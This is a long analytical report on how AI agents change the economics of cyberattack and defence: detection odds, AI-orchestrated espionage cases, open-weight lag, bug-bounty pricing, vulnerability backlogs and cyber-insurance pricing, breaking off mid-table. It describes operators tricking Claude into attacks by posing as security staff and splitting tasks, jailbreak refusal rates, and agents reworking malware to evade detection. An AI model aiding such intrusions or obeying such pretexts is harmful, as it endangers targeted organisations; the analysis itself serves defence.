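Success rates on a range don't show how often a model would succeed against a firm. The Last Ones had no defenders or defensive tools, and the model was not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. Zero Energy had automated controls, but no security team watched for intruders or responded to them.

Suppose an attack needs 20 actions that might give the attacker away, and a security team has a 10% chance of noticing each one and ending the attack. Only 12% of attacks would get through. If every attempt cost the full $168, each successful attack would cost about $1,400. With a 20% chance of detection per action, about 1% would get through, and each success would cost about $14,600. The real costs would be lower, since attacks caught early use fewer tokens. But a moderately alert team could still undo most of the fall in price since April.

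Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives some evidence that AI models' ability to evade detection lags behind their other attack skills. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on both simulated network attacks and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evading detection, it scored 52%, compared with 51% for the older model. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

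That last finding is hard to reconcile with Zero Energy. Under OpenAI's rules, a model reaches the company's top "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. A model also qualifies if it can build zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems without human help. AISI thinks its results support that rating for both Astra models. The two organisations may mean different things by "hardened", since a network can have good controls but nobody monitoring it.

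Many real networks have little active defence. The firms that Murphy and Stone describe have few security staff, so a range without defenders is a fairer model of them than of a bank. Even a firm with a daytime security team is exposed overnight. An intruder who starts at six in the evening and takes the median 15.4 hours will finish at about 9:24 the next morning. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so an attack at that speed would end before midnight.

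### What attackers have actually done

In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group that it calls GTG-1002 and attributes to the Chinese state. The operators used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The AI scouted networks, wrote exploits, tested stolen passwords and sorted stolen data, performing several operations per second at its peak.

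People chose the targets and approved the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen credentials and the final choice of what to steal. In Anthropic's worked examples, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the human spent 2 to 10 minutes. Extracting a database took Claude 2 to 6 hours and the human 5 to 20 minutes. Together, the two steps took at most half an hour of human attention, which costs up to $95 at the rates Bowley used. At that pace, one person could approve 16 such intrusions in an eight-hour day.

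Those minutes understate the human work. Claude reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. They also had to build the software that coordinated the agents, and to deceive Claude by posing as employees of a security firm and splitting the attack into tasks that looked innocent. Only a handful of the intrusions succeeded. If that means five, the success rate was one in six, which is closer to the one in ten assumed earlier than to GPT-6.2 Astra's record on Zero Energy.

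A later group automated more of the work of evading defenders. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes GTG-20006, an espionage operation with at least one Russian-speaking member, whose methods and targets fit those of a Russian state group. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly governments, diplomats and drone makers connected with Ukraine. Its AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware (malicious software), then altered and rebuilt the malware until none did. Humans intervened mainly to refine the agents' instructions.

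When a security company learned to recognise a piece of malware, its developers used to need days or weeks to rework it. GTG-20006 had largely automated that work. This is the second effect in Bono's model, where the attacker's AI reduces what each dollar of defence achieves. Anthropic says only that attackers can "at least in theory" now get past new detections faster than defenders can produce them. The effect is greatest on detection that relies on recognising known malware. A team that watches for unusual behaviour inside the network may still notice the intruder.

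The attackers in that report used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its stronger Fable or Mythos-class models. The ranges therefore show what attackers may soon be able to do with stronger models than those used in the reported cases. Anthropic can see only the use of its own models, and it picked these cases because they were unusual.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives a broader view, based on 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. About 69% of them used AI to develop tools, mostly malware. Only 6.5% used it for lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others inside a network), which is a large part of what the ranges test. So ordinary AI-assisted criminals were still using the model mainly to prepare attacks. The share of accounts that Anthropic scored as medium risk or higher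 rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second, though better detection may explain some of the rise.

In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks, even though several companies' models had reached real systems during safety tests. Two months later, the NCSC announced a "marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, but gave no count. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers were using ready-made software for running hacking agents, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The NCSC said the agents exploited only familiar weaknesses and were noisy enough to detect easily, which fits Irregular's evasion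 scores, but it warned that future tools might be quieter.

### Models that nobody can withdraw

Before testing the Astra models, AISI switched off their cyber safeguards, which an ordinary customer cannot do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that in the company's tests with jailbreaks (prompts written to trick a model into breaking its rules), Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A patient attacker could keep rewording refused requests until some got through. But a full intrusion takes many requests, and a provider that sees suspicious ones can close the account. Stolen access helps an attacker only until someone notices, though affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion group used one victim's key to an AI service for about three weeks to attack others.

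The developer of an open-weight model can't cut off attackers by closing their accounts. It publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone can run the model on private machines and remove its safeguards. The time open models take to catch up with closed ones is therefore roughly how long defenders have to prepare. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put this lag at 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a similar lag in October using a different index, and the Lyptus study found 5.7 months.

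Open models are also cheaper to run. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token run cost $46 with GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, against $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6. On simple tasks that both models always solved, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. On the long attack in The Last Ones, however, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, and DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far. In mid-2026, $1.19 was therefore not enough to complete a long attack with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though it might have paid for several successful short ones.

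The lag can also differ from one skill to another. NIST, the US standards agency, reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, failed in all 41 attempts to produce an exploit that let the attacker run code of their choice on the target. The most capable models succeeded in an average of 20 of 41 attempts.

Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did much better on whole attacks, although AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot reduced the model's offensive abilities before releasing it. The weights became public in November. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that it matched Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June, on three new ranges with stronger security than the early ones. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range. The five-month gap between the two releases is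 in line with the July estimate.

If the lag stays at four to seven months, an open-weight model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra would appear between March and June 2027. This range is extrapolated from a few models. AISI warned in July that its estimate could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat the largest jumps, though Kimi K3.1 Pro has since repeated one.

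## Do bug bounty prices reflect what an AI attacker would look for?

Of the three commercial pressures, only bug bounties put a price on individual flaws. A bounty program's owner can change that price at any time, while an insurer usually waits until a policy is up for renewal. If firms were preparing for AI attackers, bounty prices should be among the first things to change.

### How owners set the price

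An owner usually sets a maximum reward for each product in scope, and the reward below that maximum depends on how much damage the flaw allows, how easily an attacker could reach it, and how much of this the researcher has proved. In spring 2026, for example, Google set a base reward of $500 for memory-safety flaws (errors that can let an attacker read or alter off-limits memory) in its Chrome browser. Google multiplies this amount when the flaw is easier to reach or exploit, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties*.

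Few reports earn anything close to the maximum. The security company Sophos gave both its maximum rewards and its actual payments for 2025 in Sophos' *Bug bounties in the Mythos era*:

| Product | Maximum reward | Valid reports | Total paid | Highest reward paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept X Endpoint (Windows) | $80,000 | 7 | $9,600 | $2,000 |
| Sophos Central | $50,000 | 13 | $11,650 | $5,500 |
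| Sophos Firewall | $50,000 | 13 | $21,500 | $8,000 |

Sophos paid $59,400 across all its products that year, less than its maximum for a single flaw. About 420 researchers took part, so they earned $141 each on average. Since the public programme opened in December 2017, about four in five submissions have earned nothing. Sophos thinks its firewall has become harder to exploit, which would explain why nobody came near $50,000. But the payments would look the same if the people able to find such flaws had better offers elsewhere.

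Google's budget is far larger. It paid $17.1 million to 747 researchers in 2025, up from $11.8 million to 660 the year before, according to heise online's *Google: $17.1 million paid out in bug bounty program 2025*. Average earnings per researcher rose 28%, to about $22,900. Rewards also vary by product. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* describes an invitation-only event on its cloud services that produced 130 reports and $1.6 million in rewards, or about $12,300 per report. A general event in Las Vegas two months later averaged about $4,900.

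### Search cost and value to an attacker

A company could base a bounty on how much work it takes a researcher to find a flaw, or on how much the flaw is worth to an attacker. When people did all the searching, the two tended to rise and fall together. A well-defended product had few flaws that anyone could find, so each took a long time to find and was valuable to whoever had it.

AI can widen the gap between a flaw's bounty price and its value to an attacker. Suppose finding a flaw takes $5,000 worth of work and a researcher has a 60% chance of being the first to report it. The reward must be at least about $8,300 for the researcher to break even on average. Now suppose AI cuts the work to $500, but more people search with AI, so the chance of being first drops to 20%. The break-even reward falls to $2,500, so the software's owner can cut the reward by 70% and still get the report.

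The flaw's value to an attacker has not fallen. A criminal who makes $10 from each victim needs 25,000 victims to match the $250,000 that Google offers for a complete Chrome exploit, however little it cost to find the flaw. Cheap attack labour can raise that value by making more of the exposed people and firms worth attacking. Paying only the first reporter widens the gap between what a flaw is worth to a reporter and what it is worth to an attacker, because the second attacker to find it can still use it on every system that has not installed a fix.

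An owner doesn't have to match either figure. To the owner, a report is worth the damage it prevents, which depends on who else would have found the flaw. Suppose an attack through a particular flaw would cost the owner $1 million, and there is a 2% chance that an attacker finds and uses it. A report is then worth up to $20,000. If AI raises the chance to 20%, the report is worth up to $200,000. But if the owner's AI agents would catch 95% of such flaws before any attacker did, the chance falls to 1%, and the report is worth up to $10,000.

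A firm can therefore lower its bounties and still have a realistic view of AI attackers, provided it searches its own code well. A firm that copied Google's price cuts without doing that search would pay less for reports just as they became ten times more valuable to it.

### How prices moved in 2026

Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes AI agents that repeatedly scan Chrome for flaws, with a second "critic" agent to help weed out false alarms. By March 2026 the Chrome team had also received more bug reports than in all of 2025. In response, Google refocused its rewards on flaws that add to what its own search finds.

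This is the background to the $500 base reward. Researchers told SecurityWeek that some Chrome rewards had fallen to a tenth of their previous level. Google also phased out year-old bonuses for flaws that let an attacker control memory or run code. But it kept the $250,000 reward for a full exploit chain and expected to pay out more in total than in 2025.

Google raised its top Android rewards. The highest rose from $1 million to $1.5 million. It is for an exploit of Titan M, the security chip in Google's Pixel phones, that needs no action by the victim and persists on the device. The reward for the same attack without persistence rose from $500,000 to $750,000, and the reward for extracting data from the phone's secure hardware rose from $250,000 to $375,000. All three rose by exactly half, so Google may have applied a general increase without reassessing what each flaw was worth to an attacker.

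The typical buyer of a Titan M exploit would be an intelligence agency or a spyware company that wants to get into particular people's phones. Such attackers were rich and patient long before AI agents existed. Google also prioritized the kinds of flaws that are hard for AI tools to find. That is a sensible way to buy human help, but an AI attacker would look first for nearly the opposite kinds. Google is relying on its own agents to remove the easy flaws.

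In October Google raised the Chrome base reward to $2,000. It also set rewards of $4,000 for certain memory flaws in the browser's more sensitive processes and up to $20,000 for high-impact ones, according to Gangwar (2026) in *Google will pay you up to $20,000 for Chrome security bugs*. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts* that the new scheme concentrates on complex memory-safety flaws. Google cut some rewards to a tenth and then quadrupled the base within about six months, which looks like trial and error.

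Two increases in November better match what an AI attacker would look for. Google introduced a $250,000 reward for flaws in the design of its cloud that give an attacker full administrative control (Arghire, 2026, *Google Introduces $250,000 Root-in-Cloud Bug Bounty Reward*). Many customers share a cloud, so one such flaw could support a scalable attack. OpenAI raised its maximum bounty to $172,000 for exceptional critical findings (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). *'Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient'* (Hale, 2026) connects that increase directly to worries about AI attacks.

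Other owners limited the reports they would accept. Apple capped the number of open reports in August after unchecked AI findings flooded its queue (Ticong, 2026, *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood*), and Google paused its open-source programme in October (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). A cap restricts honest researchers without stopping attackers from searching for bugs.

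People who find flaws can also make money from them without reporting them to the vendor. The Russian-language article *Уязвимость в iPhone нашли не для того, чтобы закрыть* (Antipov, 2026) describes an iPhone flaw that its finders meant to lease out for a high price without telling Apple. A lease brings in money for as long as the flaw stays secret, whereas a bounty is a single payment, after which the fix destroys the exploit's value.

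AI could make leasing an exploit less attractive. Suppose a lease brings in $50,000 a month, and the bounty for the same flaw is $250,000. If the flaw stays secret for two years, the exploit's owner earns $1.2 million from the lease, far more than the bounty. If so many people are searching with AI that somebody else reports the flaw after four months, the lease earns only $200,000, and the bounty is the better offer. This applies only to products that many honest researchers examine, because a flaw in an obscure product could stay secret for years.

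### Which paid flaws can agents find?

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses bounty prices to express the impact of AI agents on real-world systems in dollars, for both attack and defence. Dollars are easier to grasp than a percentage of test problems solved, but a score based on bounties depends on the priorities of the systems' owners. At Google's spring prices, 500 Chrome flaws at the base rate would earn as much as one complete exploit chain. In October the same 500 flaws would have earned four times as much, although the agent had not changed.

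By then AI was helping researchers win the largest Chrome rewards. The security company XBOW used a publicly available OpenAI model to combine three flaws into an exploit that ran code on Windows through Chrome. The work took six days, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model* (2026). Google fixed all three flaws and paid XBOW $250,000, according to Cubbins' *Google pays record $250,000 bounty for AI-assisted Chrome exploit* (2026). Reported separately at the spring base rate, the flaws would have earned $1,500. The case shows that a price list based on what is hard for AI can quickly go out of date, but XBOW's researchers were involved, so it does not show that an agent could have done the whole job alone.

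Agents also find flaws that went unreported despite bounties. Google's agent discovered a way for an attacker who already controlled one part of Chrome to read files on the user's computer. The flaw had been in the code for more than 13 years, and Google has paid outsiders for vulnerability reports since 2010.

Michael Skelton of Bugcrowd, whom Sophos cites, sees AI having a large effect on authorization flaws, which let a user reach data or functions meant for somebody else. Researchers often find one such flaw themselves, then use AI to look for the same mistake across all of a customer's sites. Flaws that used to take years to surface now surface within hours or days. An attacker can use the same method without waiting for an owner to open a bug bounty programme.

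### What bounties leave out

A product may give attackers a way in even if no bounty programme pays researchers to examine it. Anthropic describes a criminal who downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them automatically for passwords and access keys that developers had left in the code. The criminal used those keys, and others stolen from accounts on the code-sharing site GitHub, to get into most of the victims that Anthropic could confirm. Few of those apps would have been worth examining by hand.

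Suppliers are another gap, because a firm can't open their systems to testing. In one of Anthropic's cases, criminals broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The provider could have offered its own bounty, but would have had little reason to count its customers' losses when setting the price. Software products also contain code from suppliers. Google ships about 1,700 components from outside projects with Chrome and related products.

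Bounty rules also make it hard to discover what several minor flaws can do together. According to Sophos, programmes have traditionally told researchers to stop once they have proof of a flaw, because going deeper could expose customers' data. In another of Anthropic's cases, an intruder went from a developer's stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A researcher who followed the usual rule would have stopped at the token and might have earned only the reward for a leaked credential. Sophos now suggests giving trusted researchers controlled ways to go further. XBOW's reward shows that a company can pay for a chain of flaws within its own product, but a chain that runs through several firms has no single buyer.

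Some attacks involve no software flaw. The Russian-speaking group GTG-20006 got into email accounts mainly by tricking people into approving a genuine sign-in request. Bounty programmes commonly forbid researchers to deceive employees, for good reason, so they provide little evidence of how well a firm would withstand this method. With AI, the method took less human work, because the group's agents registered the websites, sent the messages and watched for people who fell for them.

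Bounties also leave a gap around old versions of software, because the software's owner has often already paid for the flaws in them. In November 2026 the security firm Sekoia described attackers who planted code on websites that their targets were likely to visit. The code sent each phone an exploit suited to its operating system and browser. According to *Known flaws exploited on older iOS and Android* (2026), every flaw already had a fix, so reporting it again would have earned nothing. Support for old hardware also ends. In January 2025 the oldest Pixel phone on Google's list of eligible devices was the Pixel 6. Bounty programmes stop rewarding reports of a flaw once a fix exists, but attackers can still use the flaw against devices that haven't installed the fix.

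### An intruder who also collected bounties

One argument for bounties is that they give skilled people a legal way to earn money from the flaws they find. A case in Anthropic's September 2026 report complicates this. An intruder linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group claimed to have collected bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 through HackerOne from two companies the intruder had broken into and extorted. Even if that claim is false, being able to earn bounties doesn't stop someone from also extorting the companies that pay them.

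Suppose an intruder expects to make $50,000 by extorting a firm, after allowing for the risk of arrest, and the firm offers $5,000 for reporting the flaw. If the intruder can only do one, the firm must offer more than $50,000 to get the report instead of the attack. If the intruder can do both, they expect to make $55,000, and doubling the bounty only adds another $5,000. An early report leads to a fix that may shut the intruder out, so the intruder has reason to steal the data first and report the flaw afterwards.

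Sophos may have paid a bug bounty to someone connected to attacks on its customers. In 2022 it gave $20,000 to a pseudonymous researcher for reporting a zero-day that attackers were already using. The researcher claimed to be in Japan, but a device linked to the report had an internet address in China, and the attackers' targets fitted Chinese foreign policy aims. Sophos could not prove a connection between the report and the attacks, and it still believes the vast majority of reports are made in good faith.

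Even a criminal's report has some value, because the fix stops other attackers from using the flaw. Some people also report flaws they could have exploited. In 2020 the German security company Code White found a serious flaw in a Sophos firewall while trying to build an exploit for authorised tests for its clients. It reported the flaw through the bounty programme, and Sophos released a first fix the next day.

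Bounties probably work best on people like these, who would not commit extortion at any price and mainly need a reason to spend their time on one product rather than another. They are much less effective at drawing people away from crime once they are already committing it. AI may weaken bounties further, because writing up a flaw used to take time that an intruder could have spent on the next victim, and an agent can now do the writing. The intruder in Anthropic's report apparently also gathered other people's HackerOne submissions to study particular targets, so even honest reports can help an attacker who gets to read them.

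## What happened when finding flaws became cheaper than fixing them?

A bounty pays for a report, but the report protects nobody until someone fixes the flaw and users install the fix. In 2026, AI made reports so plentiful that several programmes stopped paying for them.

### Worthless reports, then good ones

curl is a free tool and code library for transferring data over the internet. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, in *The pressure*, estimates that it has perhaps 30 billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and online services. From April 2019 its bounty paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. The money came from the Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that rewards people who find flaws in open-source software (software whose code anyone can read and reuse).

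For years, more than 15% of the reports to curl described a real vulnerability. In 2025 the share fell below 5%, largely because people were submitting flaws that AI models had made up, and the maintainers had to spend time disproving them. curl ended its bounty on 31 January 2026 to remove the incentive for such reports, and the flood of them stopped for a few weeks.

The Internet Bug Bounty paused new submissions on 27 March because AI was helping people find more flaws, and the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them had "substantively shifted" (Internet Bug Bounty, 2026). Node.js, a volunteer project that had relied on the bounty's funding, then had to stop paying for reports. Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software and had offered up to $10,000 per flaw, announced on 21 April that it had discontinued payments. A day later it changed this to a temporary suspension and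 blamed "AI-generated illegitimate reports".

On the same day, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that worthless reports were no longer a problem for curl. Although curl no longer paid for reports, they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15–16% were valid. That was at least three times the 2025 share, so curl was getting at least six times as many valid reports as the year before. Curl received 18 reports on one day in May, which Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026*, compared to two months' worth in 2024.

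Nextcloud and curl may both have described their own situation correctly. Nextcloud had been paying for reports until that week, and rewards attract people who submit reports they haven't checked in the hope of being paid. When someone asked why curl's reports had improved, Stenberg, posting as bagder, answered that "the tooling changed". But curl had stopped paying only weeks before the improvement, so its experience can't separate the effect of better models from that of ending payments. Bounties don't fully explain the earlier flood of reports either, since other open-source projects that paid them, such as Ruby and Rails, had seen no comparable rise.

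False reports and too many valid ones need different remedies. A project can discourage false reports by requiring people to reproduce a flaw before they submit it, as Nextcloud does, and by banning repeat offenders. HackerOne's *Navigating the AI Wave* describes a rule that researchers are responsible for a report's quality even if an AI tool drafted it. Stenberg considered an entrance fee but rejected it, partly because it would deter some people with real findings. Even if curl had blocked every false report, it would still have had six times as many vulnerabilities to fix, and it needed more people or faster repairs to handle them.

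### How many more valid reports were there?

The OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Reports Disrupt Bug Bounty Programs* (2026) describes the surge in bug bounty reports as a surge in low-quality and fake ones. GitHub has also seen a sharp increase in reports with no real security impact, though it says the number of legitimate reports has increased too.

HackerOne reported that submissions to its platform had risen 76% in a year, reaching a record in March 2026, while the share it confirmed as exploitable held steady at about 25%. Valid submissions therefore also rose by about 76%. If 100 submissions became 176, the valid ones rose from 25 to 44 and the invalid ones from 75 to 132, so a busy maintainer could easily have noticed only the invalid ones. In McKinsey's *HackerOne CEO Kara Sprague on how AI is reshaping cybersecurity*, Sprague argues that the steady share shows the increase was real.

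HackerOne's annual totals suggest a much smaller increase than 76%. HackerOne (2026) counted 92,194 valid reports in the year to June 2026, up 9% from the 84,900 that HackerOne's *9th Edition Hacker-Powered Security Report 2025/2026* gives for the year before. If reports normally arrive evenly through the year, a 76% surge lasting about six weeks would account for the whole rise. Either the surge was brief, or HackerOne counts "valid" and "confirmed exploitable" reports differently. The announcement with the 76% figure also advertised a service for checking reports.

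The backlog grew far more than the number of valid reports did. Between 2024 and 2026, valid reports still open on HackerOne rose 131%, even though the average time to resolve one fell from 135 days to 62. In a steady queue, the number waiting equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average wait, so arrivals would have had to rise about fivefold to produce both figures. They rose far less. The likely explanation is that the average covers only resolved reports, and firms are fixing the easier flaws faster while the others stay open.

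### From a report to an installed fix

A maintainer first has to triage the report by deciding whether the flaw is real, whether anyone has already reported it, and how serious it is. Security leaders in HackerOne's survey said this takes an average of 30 hours for a critical finding. AI has made some of this work slower, because reports to curl now run to hundreds of lines and are often repetitive.

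Writing a small program that triggers a flaw used to be one of the hardest parts of a researcher's job. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that it now takes "just a prompt or two".

People are still needed to write fixes. In November, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that checks open-source code with AI, sent curl 45 suspected vulnerabilities, many with a proposed patch. Some patches were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to work through the report and write the fix. One report had the problem backwards, and its patch would have introduced the vulnerability it described. Of the 45 findings, 41 were real problems, mostly ordinary bugs, and 11 were still pending when Stenberg wrote about them. This was one scan of a mature project where earlier AI tools had already prompted 200 to 300 bug fixes, so AI patches may do better on code that still has simpler mistakes.

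The maintainers must then test that the fix closes the hole without breaking anything else. curl, for example, runs on more than 110 operating systems and 28 types of processor. They also have to look for the same mistake elsewhere in the code, because researchers now run each new batch of fixes through AI models to find what the maintainers missed, and attackers can do the same.

Even an urgent fix has to wait for a release. On 15 September a researcher at Anthropic reported a curl flaw that could let a malicious server run its own code on a machine uploading data to it. The team confirmed the flaw within hours and cut its release cycle from eight weeks to six. It released the fix on 14 October, 29 days after the report, along with fixes for 21 lesser flaws. Stenberg says the team didn't want to create new problems by rushing.

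After the release, every user still has to install the fix, so the patch window opens just as the maintainers finish.

Large companies have sped up their own repairs. *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs on Security, 2026) reported that Microsoft fixed more flaws in October than in any earlier full year, and that the company credits language models for the volume. Anthropic reported in May that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had more than five times the usual number of patches. Firms with enough engineers can therefore fix more flaws, though their customers then have more updates to test. A volunteer project that could only pay bounties from a donated fund is much less able to increase its repairs.

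### Project Glasswing's repair record

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give selected companies and open-source projects a head start on fixing the flaws that Mythos Preview could find. It publishes a running count of the flaws that its models have found in open-source software. Openwall (2026) preserves the figures for 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for 2 November:

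| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

The November figures came from a pool of 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed about a sixth of them and confirmed 94% of the reviewed flaws as real. Anthropic describes this human review as the step that limits how fast it can report flaws.

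The security firm VulnCheck counts fewer fixes than Anthropic does. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 217 findings marked fixed in Anthropic's ledger and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. The sum nearly matches Anthropic's total, so the two disagree about how many findings have been fixed. VulnCheck's Garrity (2026) had found a similar gap earlier in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, with 202 fixes in the ledger and 421 on the dashboard. The ledger withholds details until a disclosure period ends, which may explain why it shows fewer fixes.

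The figure, whether 4% or 12%, will probably rise because many of the reports were recent. Some findings will never need a patch. Anthropic sent 3,225 of them directly to maintainers without an independent check, and warns that these may include false positives.

### A growing stock of known flaws

In the 23.4 weeks between the two dates, Anthropic reported 3,491 more flaws and learned of 532 more patches. That is about 149 reports and 23 patches a week. The number of unfixed flaws changes each week by a simple rule:

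unfixed next week = unfixed this week + new reports − new fixes

At these rates, the backlog grows by 126 flaws a week and would rise from 4,458 in November to about 11,000 a year later. If maintainers fixed flaws twice as fast, it would still reach about 9,800. If Anthropic stopped reporting new flaws, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the existing backlog at the current rate.

These flaws were in the software before Anthropic found them, so keeping quiet would not have made anyone safer. Once one AI model has found a flaw, an attacker with a similar model can probably find it too. Garrity identified 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck describes one case in which another AI security team, AISLE, had found and fixed a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL well before Anthropic's report. Anthropic's models also keep finding the same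 flaws as each other. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that some November totals fell because many reported findings duplicated other Anthropic findings.

For a single flaw, the maintainers are in a race with the attacker. If they have a chance m of fixing it in any week, and an attacker has a chance a of finding it, the attacker gets there first with a probability of roughly

a / (a + m)

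Glasswing's 532 patches came out of an average stock of about 2,980 unfixed flaws, which makes m about 0.76% a week. Nobody has measured a, so the values here are only illustrations:

| Attacker's chance of finding the flaw each week | Attacker first, at the current repair rate | Attacker first, at twice that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 12% | 6% |
| 1% | 57% | 40% |

These averages treat every flaw alike, but a sensible maintainer fixes the worst ones first. If an attacker has a 1% chance each week of getting hold of a flaw, and the maintainers fix it in 29 days, like curl's in September, the attacker has only about a 4% chance of getting it before the fix comes out.

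Bounties do little to raise m. The Internet Bug Bounty gave 80% of each reward to the finder and 20% to the project. Suppose a reward is $1,000, a valid flaw takes maintainers ten hours, and every other report takes an hour to dismiss. At curl's 2026 validity rate, the project would dismiss about five other reports for each valid one, so its $200 share would come to about $13 an hour. At the 2025 rate, it would dismiss about 19 and earn about $7 an hour. The fund paid only after the project had published a fix, which avoided rewarding flaws that were still open but added nobody to fix them. Once repair is the bottleneck, a bigger reward for discovery mostly makes the queue longer, unless it brings in flaws serious enough to be fixed first. Paying for repairs would raise m more directly.

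In mid-June, Stenberg (2026) announced in *curl summer of bliss* that curl would accept no vulnerability reports from 1 July to 3 August, but that customers with paid support contracts would get full service throughout. No emergency came up, and Stenberg (2026) reports in *What the bliss taught us* that the pause brought in no new customers. He concluded that commercial users weren't worried. Some may not know that their products contain curl, and the seven weeks from the announcement to the end of the pause is not long for a company to approve a new contract. Still, if firms had been expecting attackers to use AI to search curl for flaws while its maintainers were away, a few would probably have signed up.

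curl then gave up some secrecy in order to get more help. Since 26 October it has asked researchers to report minor flaws in public, so that anyone can help assess and fix them. Over 90% of past submissions would have qualified. According to Stenberg, in *Scrutinize our assessments*, the details may now be visible for several weeks before a release contains the fix. He admits that this gives attackers slightly longer to use a flaw, and says he sees no way of avoiding it.

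### Are most of these flaws too minor to matter?

Stenberg has some of the best evidence that the backlog looks worse than it is. When Mythos Preview scanned curl in May, it listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, and the curl team accepted one, of low severity. The team accepted only five of the 45 from November, all of them also low severity. Many recent reports to curl depend on combinations of settings that nobody is likely to use. Garrity found a similar tendency across the ledger. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

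Treating a trivial flaw as a security problem also costs money, because security teams around the world check and update their systems each time curl publishes a vulnerability. If 10,000 firms each spent one hour on this at $100 an hour, the total would be $1 million, which could easily exceed the harm the flaw would ever have caused. curl has therefore become stricter about what it counts as a vulnerability, and handles the rest as ordinary bugs. Attackers have in any case used only a small share of published flaws.

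But even a small share of a large backlog can include many serious flaws. If one in 20 of Glasswing's unfixed findings were useful to an attacker, that would be about 220 flaws. On HackerOne, high and critical flaws rose from 26–28% of the total to 32%. Curl's September flaw, its first of high severity in three years, came from the same Anthropic scanner that sent the 45 mostly trivial findings in November.

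curl rated that flaw high and not critical because it is extremely difficult to exploit. The attacker needs an upload of roughly the right size, has room for only about 23 bytes of code, and must match a pattern of memory use that differs between versions of Linux and between the programs that use curl. The likeliest result of an attempt is a crash. Some of these obstacles are technical and would stop a machine as well as a person. Adapting the attack to each system, however, is mostly tedious work, and tedious work is what AI agents make cheap. A severity rating that counts such work as protection may therefore be too low for an AI attacker.

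## Do cyber insurance prices anticipate AI attackers?

When an attacker exploits a flaw before it is fixed, an insurer may have to pay for part of the damage. Insurers commit to a price for each client, usually for a year, and lose money if they misjudge attackers. Cyber premiums should therefore reflect AI attackers if any commercial price does.

### How an insurer builds a premium

An insurer prices a policy by multiplying the expected claim frequency (claims per policy per year) by the expected severity (the average cost of a claim), then adding its expenses, a charge for the capital it holds against bad years, and a profit.

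Coalition, an insurer that also sells security services, had 1.54 claims per 100 policies in 2025, with an average loss of $116,000, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026). That is about $1,790 in losses per policy. To spend 60% of premiums on claims (an illustrative share), Coalition would have to charge the average client about $3,000.

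| Kind of claim | Claims per 100 policies | Average loss | Expected cost per policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware | 0.32 | $262,000 | $840 |
| Funds transfer fraud (tricking someone into sending money) | 0.42 | $141,000 | $590 |
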